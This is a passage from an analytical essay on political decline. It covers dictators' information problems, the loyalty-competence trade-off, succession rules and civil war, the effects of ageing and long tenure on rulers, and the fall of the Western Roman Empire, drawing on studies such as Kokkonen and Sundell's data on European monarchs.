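*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2026) examines Wintrobe's idea with a formal model. When repression has made a dictator's popularity unclear, he can use force against a threat that may not exist or hold back and risk being overthrown. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a ruler loses 10 units from a crackdown and 100 from an unopposed uprising, and a real threat exists in one year out of five. A ruler who cannot tell which years are dangerous should crack down every year and lose 10, because holding back would lose him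 20 a year on average. A ruler who could see the threat would crack down only when necessary and lose an average of 2 a year. The first ruler loses 8 more a year even though he makes the best decision he can with what he knows.

### Loyalty against competence

A ruler could try to solve the problem by appointing able advisers, but they are dangerous to keep. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin analysed this trade-off in *Dictators and Their Viziers*. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach, on his blog, calls it the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In their account, a competent vizier (a ruler's chief minister) can better judge whether a plot would succeed, so he knows when betrayal is worth the risk.

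Suppose a rival asks the vizier to join a plot. The vizier gains 10 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it fails. Half of all rivals are strong and succeed 90 percent of the time, and the rest are weak and succeed 10 percent of the time. A vizier who cannot tell them apart expects to lose 5 by joining (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 20), so he always stays loyal. A vizier who recognises a strong rival expects to gain 7 (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20), so he joins. The ruler is therefore safer with a vizier who is a worse judge of people, although that vizier will also give him worse advice.

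Zakharov (2016), in *The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates*, looks at how subordinates' prospects under another ruler affect their loyalty. An able economist or general may find work under the next government, but a mediocre favourite has more reason to defend his patron because he may lose everything when the patron falls.

These models show why a ruler might sensibly prefer mediocre officials, but not how often rulers do. Carlos III, for example, was known for choosing capable ministers. The danger should be greatest for a ruler whose position is insecure, because he has more to fear from betrayal. If he fills his government with loyal but incompetent people, it may perform worse and make him more enemies.

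### What greater intelligence would change

A sufficiently intelligent ruler would stop making the first kind of error almost by definition. He would weigh the evidence correctly, foresee the consequences of his choices and avoid wars he was likely to lose.

Greater intelligence would help less with bad information. A clever ruler could compare officials' reports with tax receipts and market prices, or set several agencies to check the same facts. But suppose every governor overstates his harvest by a fifth out of fear, and also makes random mistakes. Averaging hundreds of reports removes the random mistakes but leaves the exaggeration. To correct it, the ruler needs an independent measure of the harvest, which he can't get by reasoning alone.

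A ruler could promise not to punish honest officials, but they would have to believe him. An Independent Institute review of Wintrobe's book notes that there is no easy way to punish a dictator who breaks his word. A court or parliament that could hold him to his promise would make honesty safer, but it would also limit his power. Intelligence alone does not make his promises believable, and officials may be more careful around a ruler who is good at spotting disloyalty.

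Intelligence does not correct a ruler's harmful aims, and it may make them more dangerous. Able monarchs helped their states in Ottinger and Voigtländer's data partly because most kings wanted what the study counts as success, such as land, revenue and prestige. A ruler with other aims would use the same ability to pursue them. Wintrobe wrote that Stalin "may have been extraordinarily ruthless, but he was not irrational", because the terror removed Old Bolsheviks whose first loyalty was to the party. A more intelligent Stalin might have carried out the purge more efficiently, but he would have had no more reason to stop it.

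## Succession crises and factional war among elites

Even a ruler who never makes a serious mistake will die, and the people who helped him govern may then fight over who rules next. This succession crisis can begin years before his death, because everyone at court knows it is coming. Thomas Hobbes thought a state ruled by one man would return to war whenever its ruler died unless it had a settled right of succession, which he called an "artificial eternity".

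Some of the largest empires broke up over succession, including those of Alexander the Great, Genghis Khan and Charlemagne, as the political scientist Jørgen Møller notes on OUPblog. Alexander's generals fought over his empire, and the grandsons of Genghis Khan and Charlemagne fought over the other two. A succession war can also make a state vulnerable to outsiders. Two brothers were fighting for the Inca throne when Francisco Pizarro invaded in 1531, and he exploited the split, as Kokkonen and Sundell recount in *How Medieval and Early Modern Monarchies Cheated Death*.

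### The two problems of succession

A ruler who names no heir leaves his supporters with a coordination problem. Most of them would rather keep their posts than risk a war, but each has to guess whom the others will back.

Suppose two great lords will choose between two candidates when the king dies. If both back the same man, each keeps an office worth 10. If they back different men, they fight, and the winner gains 14 while the loser loses 10. With even odds, a lord expects only 2 from the war (0.5 × 14 − 0.5 × 10), so both would prefer to agree. But if neither has any idea which candidate the other will choose, they will back different men half the time.

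Each lord also has a reason to raise troops in secret. If he does and the other does not, he might win three times out of four, which raises his expected gain from a war to 8 (0.75 × 14 − 0.25 × 10). If both do, the advantage disappears and the kingdom has two private armies. One of the lords may even try to overthrow the king while he is alive, since the leader of a successful coup becomes the obvious person for everyone else to support.

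Naming an heir settles who will rule next, but it gives the heir a motive to remove the king, and he gains the means as courtiers gather around him. The political scientist John Herz called this the crown-prince problem in 1952. Elizabeth I of England told the Scottish ambassador that she refused to name a successor because her people always "have their eyes fixed upon the person who is next to succeed".

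How dangerous an heir is depends partly on his age. Suppose the king has K years left to live and the heir has L, and a coup would succeed with probability *p* and otherwise cost the heir his life. An heir who waits will reign for L − K years. One who strikes now can expect *p*L years. Waiting is better if

K/L < 1 − *p*.

Suppose a king has 15 years left to live and a coup against him would succeed half the time. A son with 40 years left would get 25 years on the throne by waiting and could expect 20 from a coup, so he waits. A brother with 20 years left would get only 5 by waiting and could expect 10 from a coup, so he has good reason to attempt one.

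The economist Gordon Tullock argued in 1987 that primogeniture, the rule that the eldest son inherits, deals with both uncertainty over the succession and the threat an heir poses to the king. The law picks the heir, so the lords know whom to back, and the heir is usually a generation younger than the king, so he can expect to outlive him. Other rules solve at most one of these problems. Under election, as in the Holy Roman Empire, the king has no crown prince to fear, but nobody knows who will follow him. Under agnatic seniority, common in early Slavic states, the throne passes to the king's oldest brother, who may die before he can inherit. Some kings chose their own heirs, but they often put off the choice or changed their minds. Such confusion helped bring about the Norman invasion of England in 1066.

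### What primogeniture cost

A king's eldest son is very unlikely to be the best person for the job. Carlos II of Spain, the inbred king whose reign Ottinger and Voigtländer studied, inherited the throne, and no elector would have chosen him for his abilities. The eleventh-century philosopher al-Ghazali gave the usual defence of hereditary succession, that a century of a sultan's tyranny did less damage than one year of subjects tyrannising each other.

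Primogeniture also put children on the throne. When King John of England died in 1216, his heir Henry III was nine. Henry's regent had to fight a civil war against a French prince who wanted the crown, and the regency made political concessions, including repeatedly confirming Magna Carta.

Father-to-son succession works only while the ruler has a son. The Capetian kings of France passed the throne from father to son for some 300 years, partly because they were lucky enough to keep having sons who survived them. Their direct male line ended in 1328, and a dispute over whether a claim could pass through a woman led to the Hundred Years' War.

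### Who lost the throne

To test Tullock's argument, Kokkonen and Sundell collected data on 961 monarchs who ruled 42 European states between 1000 and 1800 (*Delivering Stability*, 2014). They counted a monarch as deposed if domestic opponents murdered him or forced him to abdicate, or if he died in a civil war.

| | Primogeniture | Election | Agnatic seniority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monarchs | 451 | 386 | 124 |
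| Share deposed | 16 percent | 49 percent | 57 percent |
| Average reign | 21.6 years | 12.4 years | 9.1 years |
| Depositions per 100 years of rule | 0.7 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Average age gap between monarch and successor | 22.3 years | 15.3 years | 9.6 years |

The yearly rate of deposition is the share of kings deposed divided by the average length of a reign, and it differs even more between succession rules than the share does. The rates also fit the heir's calculation above, because the rate was highest under the rule with the smallest age gap.

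Primogeniture spread over time alongside parliaments and stronger states, so a raw comparison of succession rules could be misleading. When Kokkonen and Sundell controlled only for the period, they found that primogeniture cut the risk of deposition by 75 percent compared with election. When they also controlled for parliaments, religion, foreign threats and the age of the state, the reduction was 63 percent. In a stricter test, they took the 12 states that changed their succession rule and compared each only with its own past. The risk was still about 65 percent lower under primogeniture. Parliaments had appeared to halve the risk in comparisons between states, but that effect vanished in the stricter test.

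Only kings who were already strong may have been able to impose primogeniture, and their strength would then explain both the new law and their safety. Comparing a state with its own past does not rule this out. Kokkonen and Sundell also counted a new succession law only if an heir had taken the throne under it and survived his first year. Failed attempts to introduce primogeniture therefore count against the older system, which makes primogeniture look somewhat safer than it was. The gap in the raw figures is probably too large for this bias to explain much of it, and a second measure based on actual practice gave similar results.

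The evidence on why primogeniture worked is weaker. Monarchs succeeded by brothers were four to six times as likely to have been deposed as monarchs succeeded by sons, which fits the idea that brothers are more dangerous heirs. But whoever overthrows a monarch has little reason to let the monarch's son inherit, so some of the difference may arise because depositions keep sons from the throne. Kokkonen and Sundell acknowledge this problem.

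Relatives could protect a king as well as threaten him. *Blood Is Thicker than Water* (Kokkonen, Krishnarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that a larger family lowered the risk of deposition in 27 European monarchies. Female relatives reduced the danger from inside and outside the family, while male relatives mainly reduced the danger from outside. A son might be a rival to his father, but he also gave other nobles less to gain from rebelling.

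Wang (2018) studied more than 1,000 monarchs in Europe and China and found that Chinese emperors, whose marriage customs gave them sons more reliably, faced fewer palace coups. In the eighteenth century they reigned on average 12 years longer than European monarchs, though that average covers only a handful of emperors, two of whom reigned for about sixty years. Kokkonen and Sundell think the Catholic Church's insistence on monogamy helped European kings by leaving fewer sons to fight over the throne, while Wang thinks it hurt them by leaving some with no son at all. Both effects are probably real, and which was larger would depend on how many sons survived childhood.

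European kings became safer over time. Kokkonen and Sundell report that the criminologist Manuel Eisner found 1.1 murders per 100 years of rule in the eleventh century and 0.19 in the eighteenth. At those rates, a king's chance of being murdered during a 20-year reign fell from about 20 percent to about 4 percent. Eisner noted that the decline coincided with the spread of primogeniture but did not test whether one caused the other.

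### Whether safer kings meant safer states

A king's safety is relevant to decline only if it helps his state. It might help, because a ruler who fears a coup has reason to spend money buying off rivals, while one who expects to reign for decades and leave the throne to his son can invest in roads, courts and an army.

Kokkonen and Sundell found, however, that primogeniture at first made a monarch more likely to lose his throne to a foreign enemy, perhaps because it produced child kings and poor commanders. This disadvantage became an advantage only after 200 to 300 years. That delay may explain why many nobles preferred to elect a grown man who could lead them in battle.

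Of the 19 states that had primogeniture throughout, 10 were still independent at the end of the period. Eight united peacefully with another state, mostly because one person inherited both crowns, and only Mallorca was conquered. All 11 states that kept election or agnatic seniority lost their independence, nine of them through conquest. Poland adopted a hereditary succession law in 1791, but its neighbours destroyed the state before the law took effect.

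Geography could explain much of this pattern. Several of the conquered states, including Serbia, Bosnia and the Byzantine Empire, lay in the path of Ottoman expansion. The Ottomans did not practise primogeniture either, and their sultans at times had their brothers killed. The Byzantine Empire had also lasted for many centuries without a fixed rule of succession. Kokkonen and Sundell call their evidence on state survival tentative, which seems right, but their evidence that primogeniture protected kings is much stronger.

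### Civil wars after natural deaths

Kokkonen and Sundell tested whether a ruler's death itself causes violence, which comparing succession rules does not show. A state in turmoil is likely to lose its king and to have a civil war, and either may happen first. They therefore treated kings' natural deaths as natural experiments, much as Jones and Olken did with modern leaders, and checked whether civil wars were more common than usual afterward.

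*Leadership Succession and the Risk of Civil War in Autocratic Europe* (Opalo 2020) presents the findings of a study of 28 states over 800 years. Successions after natural deaths substantially increased the risk of civil war, and primogeniture reduced that risk. Wars of succession declined drastically when hereditary monarchies replaced elective ones.

A natural death is easier to anticipate than an accidental one, because a court can watch an old king weaken for years. If rivals start fighting before he dies, a study that counts only wars that begin after his death will miss some of the damage and could understate the effect of an approaching succession.

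### Modern dictators who died in office

Modern autocracies seem to handle a ruler's death much better. Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Erica Frantz studied all 79 autocrats who died of natural causes in office between 1946 and 2012. In *When Dictators Die* (2016), they conclude that most changes of leader create an opening for a change of regime but that death in office does not. Good Authority's *What happens when ailing dictators die?* gives their main results:

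| | After a natural death | After other exits |
|---|---|---|
| Regime intact the following year | 87 percent | 43 percent |
| Regime intact five years later | 76 percent | 32 percent |
| Coup in the same year | 6 percent | 32 percent |

"Regime" here means the group in power and its rules for governing. Islam Karimov had led Uzbekistan since independence when he died in September 2016. His prime minister took over smoothly, even though the constitution gave the interim post to the chairman of the Senate.

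Selection explains much of the gap between the columns. A dictator who dies of natural causes in office has survived every plot against him, usually because the people around him preferred to keep him. These men had ruled for an average of 16 years, compared with seven for autocrats who left in other ways. Michigan State University's *When dictators die, stability reigns* (2016) quotes the study's explanation that they leave behind people "who support the status quo and the perks that it affords them". Coups and revolts, by contrast, happen because powerful people or large crowds already want a change, and some revolts bring down the whole regime.

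The percentages therefore do not show that a leader's death is harmless, because the risk after a death should be compared with the risk in years when no leader died. Of the regimes that survived the first year after a leader's death, about 87 percent (0.76/0.87) also survived the next four, which implies a risk of about 3 percent a year. The risk in the first year was 13 percent, roughly four times as high. Part of the drop may come from the weakest regimes collapsing first. The estimate is rough because only about ten regimes failed in the first year, but it agrees with the medieval evidence.

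Political parties are a more promising explanation than selection for why modern regimes cope better with a ruler's death than medieval kingdoms did. Selection cannot explain the difference, because a medieval king who died in his bed had also escaped deposition. A ruling party helps its members agree on a successor and gives them some assurance that they will keep their positions under him. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz found that 22 percent of highly personalised dictatorships, which lacked a strong party or military, collapsed when the leader died, compared with 6 percent of institutionalised dictatorships. An interview in Meduza's *A very grim portrait* (2023) gives a similar estimate, that about 80 percent of personalist regimes survive the leader's death.

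A party that exists only in name cannot manage a succession. Guinea had a ruling party, a constitution and regular elections when President Sékou Touré died in 1984. The army seized power before his colleagues could choose a successor and immediately dissolved the party.

A royal family with a clear succession rule can play the same role as a party. Among nine modern absolute monarchies, Kokkonen and Sundell found that the three with primogeniture (Bahrain, Brunei and Morocco) had deposed none of their 11 monarchs since the early twentieth century, while the other six had deposed 11 of 33. Nine countries are too few to separate the effect of primogeniture from that of their other differences.

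Møller is more pessimistic about modern dictatorships, writing that many do not outlive their first leader. His claim and the 87 percent figure can both be true. A study of leaders who died in office excludes dictatorships that fell while their founders were alive, and the 79 deaths include later leaders whose regimes had already survived a succession.

A regime can also survive its ruler's death but change course, as China's did after Mao. The economist Bryan Caplan thinks succession is one of the times when a totalitarian state is most likely to soften.

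### A contingent date and a structural danger

When a king dies, how many sons he has, and whether the eldest survives childhood are about as much a matter of chance as anything in politics. If John of England had lived another ten years, he would have left a grown heir.

The danger is structural if every king's death carries a risk of war, since all kings die. Suppose an elective monarchy changes rulers every 12.5 years and each succession has a 10 percent chance of causing war. The chance of at least one such war in 200 years is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81 percent. For a hereditary monarchy with nine successions in the same period and a 3 percent risk at each, the chance is about 24 percent (1 − 0.97⁹). Replacing any one king would hardly alter these figures, but changing the succession law would alter them a great deal. The danger is therefore structural with respect to rulers but not institutions.

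The example also shows that the frequency of successions matters as much as the safety of each one. *The Changing of the Guard*, by Cornell, Knutsen and colleagues, uses a thousand years of European data and two centuries of worldwide data. It found that some relatively democratic systems had a higher overall probability of succession-related civil war than some autocracies, mainly because they changed leaders more often. To illustrate with invented numbers, a 1 percent risk at a succession every four years averages 0.25 percent a year, while a 5 percent risk at a succession every 25 years averages 0.2 percent.

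Chance plays a larger part in whether a succession war brings down an empire than in whether the war happens at all. England survived the war of 1216 even though a French prince had joined it. The Incas happened to be fighting each other when Pizarro arrived.

Succession crises require that the ruler eventually need replacing and that he govern through delegates with their own interests and forces. A long-lived ruler must still be replaced eventually, and his long life can worsen the crown-prince problem, in which a named heir has reason to seize power early. The longer the ruler is expected to live, the shorter the reign the heir can expect if he waits, and an heir who doesn't expect to outlive the ruler gains nothing by waiting. A ruler who never died would not need to name an heir.

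Delegates can remove even a healthy ruler. Kokkonen and Sundell cite the political scientist Milan Svolik's finding that most authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 did so by unconstitutional means, and that members of the ruling elite organised more than two-thirds of those removals. Factional war therefore requires only that a ruler govern through delegates, as nearly every ruler does once his state has grown too large for his own household to run. Elite overproduction makes factional war worse by adding ambitious people who have little to lose.

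A state can keep its delegates and still give them less reason to fight. Cornell and colleagues stress limits on what a new ruler may do, because these protect the losing side. In the example of the two lords, the loser of a war lost 10 and the winner gained 14. If courts and a parliament guaranteed 8 to the lord whose candidate failed and limited the other to 12, neither would have much to gain from raising an army.

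## Ageing rulers and the effects of long tenure

A ruler who stays in power for decades is affected by ageing and, separately, by the years in office themselves. Ageing brings illness, failing judgement and a short horizon, because an old man has little time left to benefit from anything he builds. Long tenure can also make his rule worse. He may hold beliefs that were accurate when he took power but no longer are, and he may have removed everyone who could correct them. He may depend on favourites he no longer dares to dismiss, or keep a failed policy because dropping it would mean admitting his own mistake. Ending ageing would remove the illness and lengthen the horizon, but the effects of tenure would remain and have longer to build up.

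Muammar Gaddafi seized power in Libya in 1969, at 27. He was in his late thirties and had ruled for about a decade when the economy began a long decline, which *The Dictator Effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2012) dates to the 1980s and 1990s. Old age cannot explain that decline. His long tenure might, but the price of oil also collapsed in the 1980s, and Libya's economy depended on oil.

### Why dictators are getting older

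*The Case Against Eternal Life* (Nyrup, 2025) reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed near 55. It attributes the steady age of democratic leaders to institutions that replace them regularly. Nyrup found that medicine keeping dictators alive and their growing ability to hold on to power explained the rise better than their taking power later in life.

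*The Age of World Leaders* (Stockemer and Kolodziejczyk, 2025) reports that the average president or prime minister in the 2020s is slightly over 60, about what we would expect from combining Nyrup's two groups. *One in ten people are older than 65* (Ritchie, 2026) compiles data on the current leaders of more than 140 countries. None of the 25 liberal democracies has a leader who has served more than ten years, but some autocrats have served more than forty. Paul Biya of Cameroon is 93 and has been in office since he was almost 50.

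Nyrup argues that ageing dictators bring lower growth, more repression and more international conflict, but it is hard to tell how much of this harm comes from age and how much from long tenure. A leader's age is his age on taking power plus his years in office, so if dictators are not taking power much later than before, most of the ten-year rise in their age must come from longer tenure.

### Short horizons

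The economist Mancur Olson compared a secure dictator to a "stationary bandit", who limits his theft so that there will be something left to steal next year. A dictator who expects to lose power soon behaves like a roving bandit and takes what he can. Suppose a road costs a ruler 10 units and adds 1 unit a year to his revenue. Building it doubles his money if he has 20 years left in power, but loses him half of it if he has five.

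Jong-A-Pin and Mierau (2022), in *No Country for Old Men*, model a dictator who spreads the economy's resources over his expected reign. In the model, a higher risk of death or overthrow shortens his horizon and lowers growth. They tested the model on dictators from 116 countries and found that growth fell as dictators aged. The economist Christian Bjørnskov, in Børsen's *Gamle diktatorer viser os* (2021), puts the fall at about 1 percentage point of annual growth between a dictator's 60th and 70th birthdays.

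Jong-A-Pin and Mierau report that the result holds when they account for tenure, which makes theirs the most direct attempt to separate the effects of age and tenure. However, their method can only partly separate them, because they controlled for each dictator's fixed characteristics and for each calendar year. A dictator's age is the current year minus his year of birth, and his tenure is the current year minus the year he took power, so these controls make it impossible to measure a steady yearly effect of either. The finding must therefore come from growth falling faster at some ages than at others. That fits the theory reasonably well, because the risk of death rises slowly in middle age and steeply in old age. But the effects of tenure could also worsen at an increasing rate.

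A short horizon does less harm if the ruler cares who comes next. Bjørnskov notes that monarchies largely escape the problem, because the family's horizon stays long even when the king's is short. Ending ageing would not eliminate short horizons, because a dictator who expects a coup next year has one at any age.

Old age also gives a ruler some political protection, because opponents can wait for the ruler to die. *Alternation through Death* (2018) studied 160 countries from 1960 to 2008 and found that violent rebellion became less likely as a dictator aged, while a democratic leader's age made no difference. The Venetians elected their doge for life and chose men who were 68 on average, while European kings took the throne at an average age of 33. The paper notes that Venice had few coups or wars between families. Selection may explain part of the modern pattern, since a dictator whose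 country is prone to rebellion is less likely to reach old age in office. But the finding fits a crown prince's calculation about whether to wait, and it suggests that a ruler who did not age would lose some protection.

### Years in office

Papaioannou and van Zanden studied 58 countries in Africa and the Near East between 1960 and 2009. Each additional year a ruler spent in office lowered annual growth in income per head by 0.13 percentage points, or 2.6 points after 20 years. Growth averaged about 1.6 percent in their data, and the average ruler had served a little over nine years. The estimate therefore implies that growth in a typical country would stop by about a ruler's twenty-first year.

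Papaioannou and van Zanden explain the decline by the dictator's dilemma, in which a feared ruler cannot trust what he hears. Many dictators begin as leaders of a team that has staged a coup or won a disputed election. They gradually remove its independent members and rely on relatives and others who tell them what they want to hear. Papaioannou and van Zanden call this a "disinformation trap". In later work, they added that long rule may also change a dictator's personality.

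The calculation assumes that growth does not affect how long a ruler lasts. But a weak economy makes coups more likely, so rulers with poor records should tend to fall early. That would make long-serving rulers look better than they are, so the true effect of tenure could be larger than estimated.

A more serious problem is that their main regressions do not control for the ruler's age. Rulers get a year older with each year in office, and Bjørnskov's figure of 1 point over ten years, or 0.1 points a year, is close to their 0.13. The two studies may largely have measured the same decline.

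Papaioannou and van Zanden found the effect mainly in young states, such as most of those in sub-Saharan Africa. It disappeared in states with a long history, such as Egypt and Ethiopia, and they found no clear effect in oil producers. Rulers age at much the same rate in old and young states, so biological ageing alone cannot explain the difference. Weak institutions might let a ruler dismiss his critics and fill the government with relatives, or they might equally let an old ruler plunder the treasury because he has few years left. The pattern is better evidence that institutions matter than it is of which of these two causes they restrain.

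### Two long reigns

The Qianlong emperor ruled China from 1735. He gave up the throne in 1796, at 84, to avoid reigning longer than his grandfather, but he kept his power. For the last two decades of his life he relied on Heshen, a young guardsman who caught his attention in 1775 and joined the Grand Council, the empire's highest body of advisers, the next year. Heshen used his position to build a vast fortune and a network of officials who paid for his protection. In 1796 the White Lotus Rebellion broke out in central China, and commanders embezzled much of the money meant for fighting it.

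The new emperor, Jiaqing, could do nothing about Heshen, his father's favourite, while his father, Qianlong, lived. Qianlong died in February 1799, and within weeks Jiaqing had arrested Heshen, confiscated his property and ordered him to kill himself. The dynasty survived, and Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's data show that modern autocracies usually do too when a leader dies in office.

Qianlong was 64 and still vigorous when he promoted Heshen. Frailty may explain why he later left so much to Heshen, but it does not explain the promotion. An emperor who never aged might have supervised Heshen more closely, but he would have had the same reasons to trust him and to avoid admitting a mistake, reasons a successor did not have. Population growth was also straining the empire by the 1790s, so a better minister might have weakened the rebellion without preventing it.

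The Soviet leadership grew old together under Leonid Brezhnev. He came to power in 1964, when he and his colleagues removed Nikita Khrushchev, whose constant reorganisations had threatened officials' careers. Brezhnev offered officials secure posts, which made another coup less likely but kept the same people in office for many years. By the early 1980s the average age in the Politburo, the party's ruling committee, was around 70, and Brezhnev had been seriously ill for years.

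Brezhnev died in November 1982, at 75. His colleagues chose Yuri Andropov, who was 68 and died after 15 months, many of them spent in hospital. They then chose Konstantin Chernenko, who was 72 and already ill, and who died after 13 months. They did not choose a younger man until March 1985, when they picked Mikhail Gorbachev. He was 54, ten years older than Stalin had been when he took power. An old leader suited colleagues who wanted to keep their posts or hoped for a turn themselves, because he would not rule for long.

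Andropov and Chernenko were old but had hardly any tenure at the top, whereas Gaddafi in the 1980s was younger and had ruled for years. Their illnesses clearly weakened the leadership. Andropov began to replace officials but died before getting far. The men around him had held high office for decades, so the effects of long tenure could persist even though the leader changed. If people had stopped ageing in 1964, Brezhnev would have stayed healthy, but his promise to the officials would still have kept them in place. The economy was slowing for other reasons too, so a younger Politburo would not necessarily have restored growth.

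### A dictator who did not age

Rulers have taken an interest in living longer. In September 2025 an open microphone at a parade in Beijing picked up Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping, both 72, talking about organ transplants and living to 150. The Kremlin has made anti-ageing research a priority, according to *Can Putin live to 1,000?* (Sowerby, 2026). Stalin also had a life-extension programme, and the economist Bryan Caplan estimated an 80 percent chance that Stalin would still be ruling Russia if it had succeeded.

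The Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg disagreed in an interview published as *Oxford’s Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris 2018). He had used data on political leaders to estimate how age affects a ruler's risk of losing power, and then modelled a world in which authoritarian leaders did not age. On average, they stayed in power four years longer than the normal "something like 12 years or more". Most dictators, he said, fall to the people around them. Sandberg called this "a little statistical model" and does not appear to have published it, so other researchers cannot check its data or assumptions.

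If a ruler's risk of leaving office is the same every year, an average tenure of 12 years implies an annual risk of 1/12, or 8.3 percent, and an average of 16 years implies 1/16, or 6.25 percent. Removing ageing therefore lowers the annual risk by 2.1 percentage points, a quarter of the total. Papaioannou and van Zanden's data give a similar starting point, since about 89 percent of rulers stayed in office from one year to the next. That is an annual risk of 11 percent and an average tenure of about nine years, which would rise to about twelve if a quarter of the risk disappeared.

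Sandberg described a hazard that is high when a dictator first takes power, falls as he gets rid of his competitors and then slowly rises, partly because he is ageing. Ageing would account for far less than a quarter of the risk in his first years and for more of it later.

The calculation also assumes that other risks would stay the same. Rivals who are willing to wait for an old ruler to die might strike if he were never going to die. But a healthy ruler might keep supporters who would desert him if he were sick and could no longer reward them. Nobody knows which effect would be larger.

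Even if the average is right, it hides the rulers who matter most. Suppose ageing adds the same 2.1 points to every ruler's annual risk, but their other risks vary.

| Annual risk from other causes | Average reign with ageing | Average reign without ageing | Chance of ruling for a century without ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 percent | 12 years | 16 years | 0.2 percent |
| 1 percent | 32 years | 100 years | 37 percent |
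| 0.1 percent | 46 years | 1,000 years | 90 percent |

Ending ageing would do little to lengthen a typical dictator's rule, but it would greatly lengthen the rule of one who faces almost no other risk. If 2 percent of dictators belonged in the bottom row and the rest in the top one, that 2 percent would make up about nine out of ten of those still ruling after a century.

Existing data can hardly show whether such rulers exist. Dictators with a 1 percent and a 0.1 percent risk of losing power from causes other than ageing would now have reigns of similar length, because ageing would end most of those reigns, and there are few very long reigns to compare. Three leaders in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data lasted more than four decades. Omar Bongo of Gabon and King Hussein of Jordan died of illness in office, which suggests that ageing was by then their main danger. But a revolt overthrew Gaddafi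 after 42 years, so a ruler can look secure for decades and still be vulnerable.

Stalin was unusually good at eliminating rivals, but Caplan's estimate would require him to have been extraordinarily secure. To have an 80 percent chance of surviving another 65 years, from 1953, when he died, to Sandberg's interview, he would have needed an annual risk of about 0.34 percent. That is about one-eighteenth of the risk that an average dictator would face without ageing, and lower than the rate of about 0.45 percent a year at which empires collapsed in Arbesman's data.

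No one knows how a century in office would affect a ruler's judgement, whether the ruler was an unageing human or an AI system. The longest tenure in Papaioannou and van Zanden's data is 46 years. If the effect they estimate kept growing linearly, it would take 13 percentage points off annual growth after a hundred years, which hardly any state could survive. Either the damage levels off, or it would eventually bring down even a ruler safe from rivals.

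## The fall of the Western Roman Empire

Nine emperors ruled the Western Roman Empire between 455 and 476, none for much more than five years, so it did not suffer from long tenure in its last decades. In 376 Roman rule still stretched from Hadrian's Wall to the Persian frontier, under emperors who shared the government between west and east. A century later the western half no longer existed as a state, while the eastern half carried on with the same institutions. This difference makes Rome a good case for testing whether internal decay or external shocks bring an empire down.

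### From Gibbon to 210 causes

Edward Gibbon, whose history of the empire began to appear in 1776, gave the most famous explanation of its fall. His *General Observations on the Fall of the Roman Empire in the West* begins with an ancient dispute about Rome's rise. Most Greeks attributed it to fortune, but one wiser Greek historian looked for deeper causes. Gibbon also looked for deep causes of the decline, which he called "the natural and inevitable effect of immoderate greatness" (reprinted in Liberty Fund's *Edward Gibbon wonders if Europe will avoid the same fate*). He thought that once "time or accident" had removed the empire's supports, it gave way under its own weight, so almost any trigger would have been enough.

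It is difficult to blame the fall on Rome's size, because the empire had been immoderately large for centuries. Gibbon saw this, and was more surprised that it had lasted so long than that it fell. He may also have reached his verdict early. *Gibbon Observed* (Ghosh, 2012) points out that his memoirs date the essay containing the verdict to before 1774, and he did not publish his narrative of the west's last century until 1781.

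Two centuries later the German historian Alexander Demandt collected 210 causes that writers had proposed for the fall. The University of Washington's English version, *210 Reasons for decline of Roman Empire*, includes both absolutism and anarchy, as well as celibacy, bureaucracy and blood poisoning. Another entry, "Bolshevization", probably reflects twentieth-century concerns more than fifth-century conditions. The list has separate entries for attacks by Germans, Huns and "riding nomads", although the last two overlap.

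Many of the 210 proposed causes are compatible. For example, the Huns may have triggered the fall of an empire that bankruptcy had already made vulnerable. But with so many candidates, a single case can do little to rule any of them out. By the formula Fearon uses, one fall and 210 proposed causes leave 1 − 210 − 1 = −210 degrees of freedom. Scheidel, in *Explaining empire*, complains that historians of Rome assign causes arbitrarily and rarely compare Rome with other empires. He proposes testing their claims with counterfactuals about foreign threats, resistance at home and conflict within the elite.

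### Was the empire already failing?

A. H. M. Jones made the argument for internal weakness more precise in *The Later Roman Empire* (1964). He thought that too few peasants supported too many "idle mouths" in the late empire, including soldiers, officials, clergy and rich landowners. Heavy taxes then drove farmers off poorer land. But Jones did not believe that this destroyed the state. *Prologue to Part Two*, by his former student Michael Arnheim, quotes him concluding that barbarian attacks "probably played a major part" in the fall of the west, and rejecting "senile decay". The New York Review of Books interpreted him as saying that the barbarians were the biggest single cause.

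Archaeology has since undermined much of the economic case. The historian Peter Heather explains in History & Policy that the old picture of a ruined fourth-century countryside rested on complaints about taxes, reports of inflation and a sharp drop in inscriptions. In the 1950s the French archaeologist Georges Tchalenko found stone villages near Antioch that had prospered in the fourth century and afterwards. Most peasants built in materials that leave less trace, so nobody knew whether these villages were typical.

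From the 1970s, archaeologists surveyed the countryside field by field, collecting buried pottery that modern ploughs had brought to the surface. Dense scatters show where people lived, and experts can often date Roman pots to within ten or twenty years, so the survey teams could count the settlements occupied in each period. The count was highest in the fourth century, except in northern Britain and north-eastern Gaul. Total farm output was therefore probably higher than ever just before the west collapsed.

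The other signs of decay also have milder explanations. Prices rose steeply only when measured in silver coins, because the government reduced the silver in each coin to pay a growing army. Landowners stopped paying for inscriptions that advertised their service on town councils after the state confiscated the councils' funds. Many of them then joined the imperial bureaucracy, so a good part of Jones's "idle mouths" had already been non-producers supported at local expense.

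This evidence does not prove that the rural economy was healthy. Heather concedes that more settlements could mean poorer peasants, as they did in England before the Black Death, and that pottery cannot show how heavily the state taxed them. Structural-demographic theory also predicts a crowded countryside before a crisis. The surveys rule out an economy that had already collapsed, but the state may still have had very little to spare.

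Heather thinks the empire had very little to spare, and he blames Persia. From the 230s the new Sasanian dynasty made Persia a rival superpower, which defeated three Roman emperors. Rome needed some fifty years to find the men and money to contain it. Emperors then spent much of their time in the east, and ambitious generals took their place in the west. The empire now needed more than one emperor at a time, and it had already used up the reserves that might have helped it meet another emergency.

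### Stronger neighbours and the Huns

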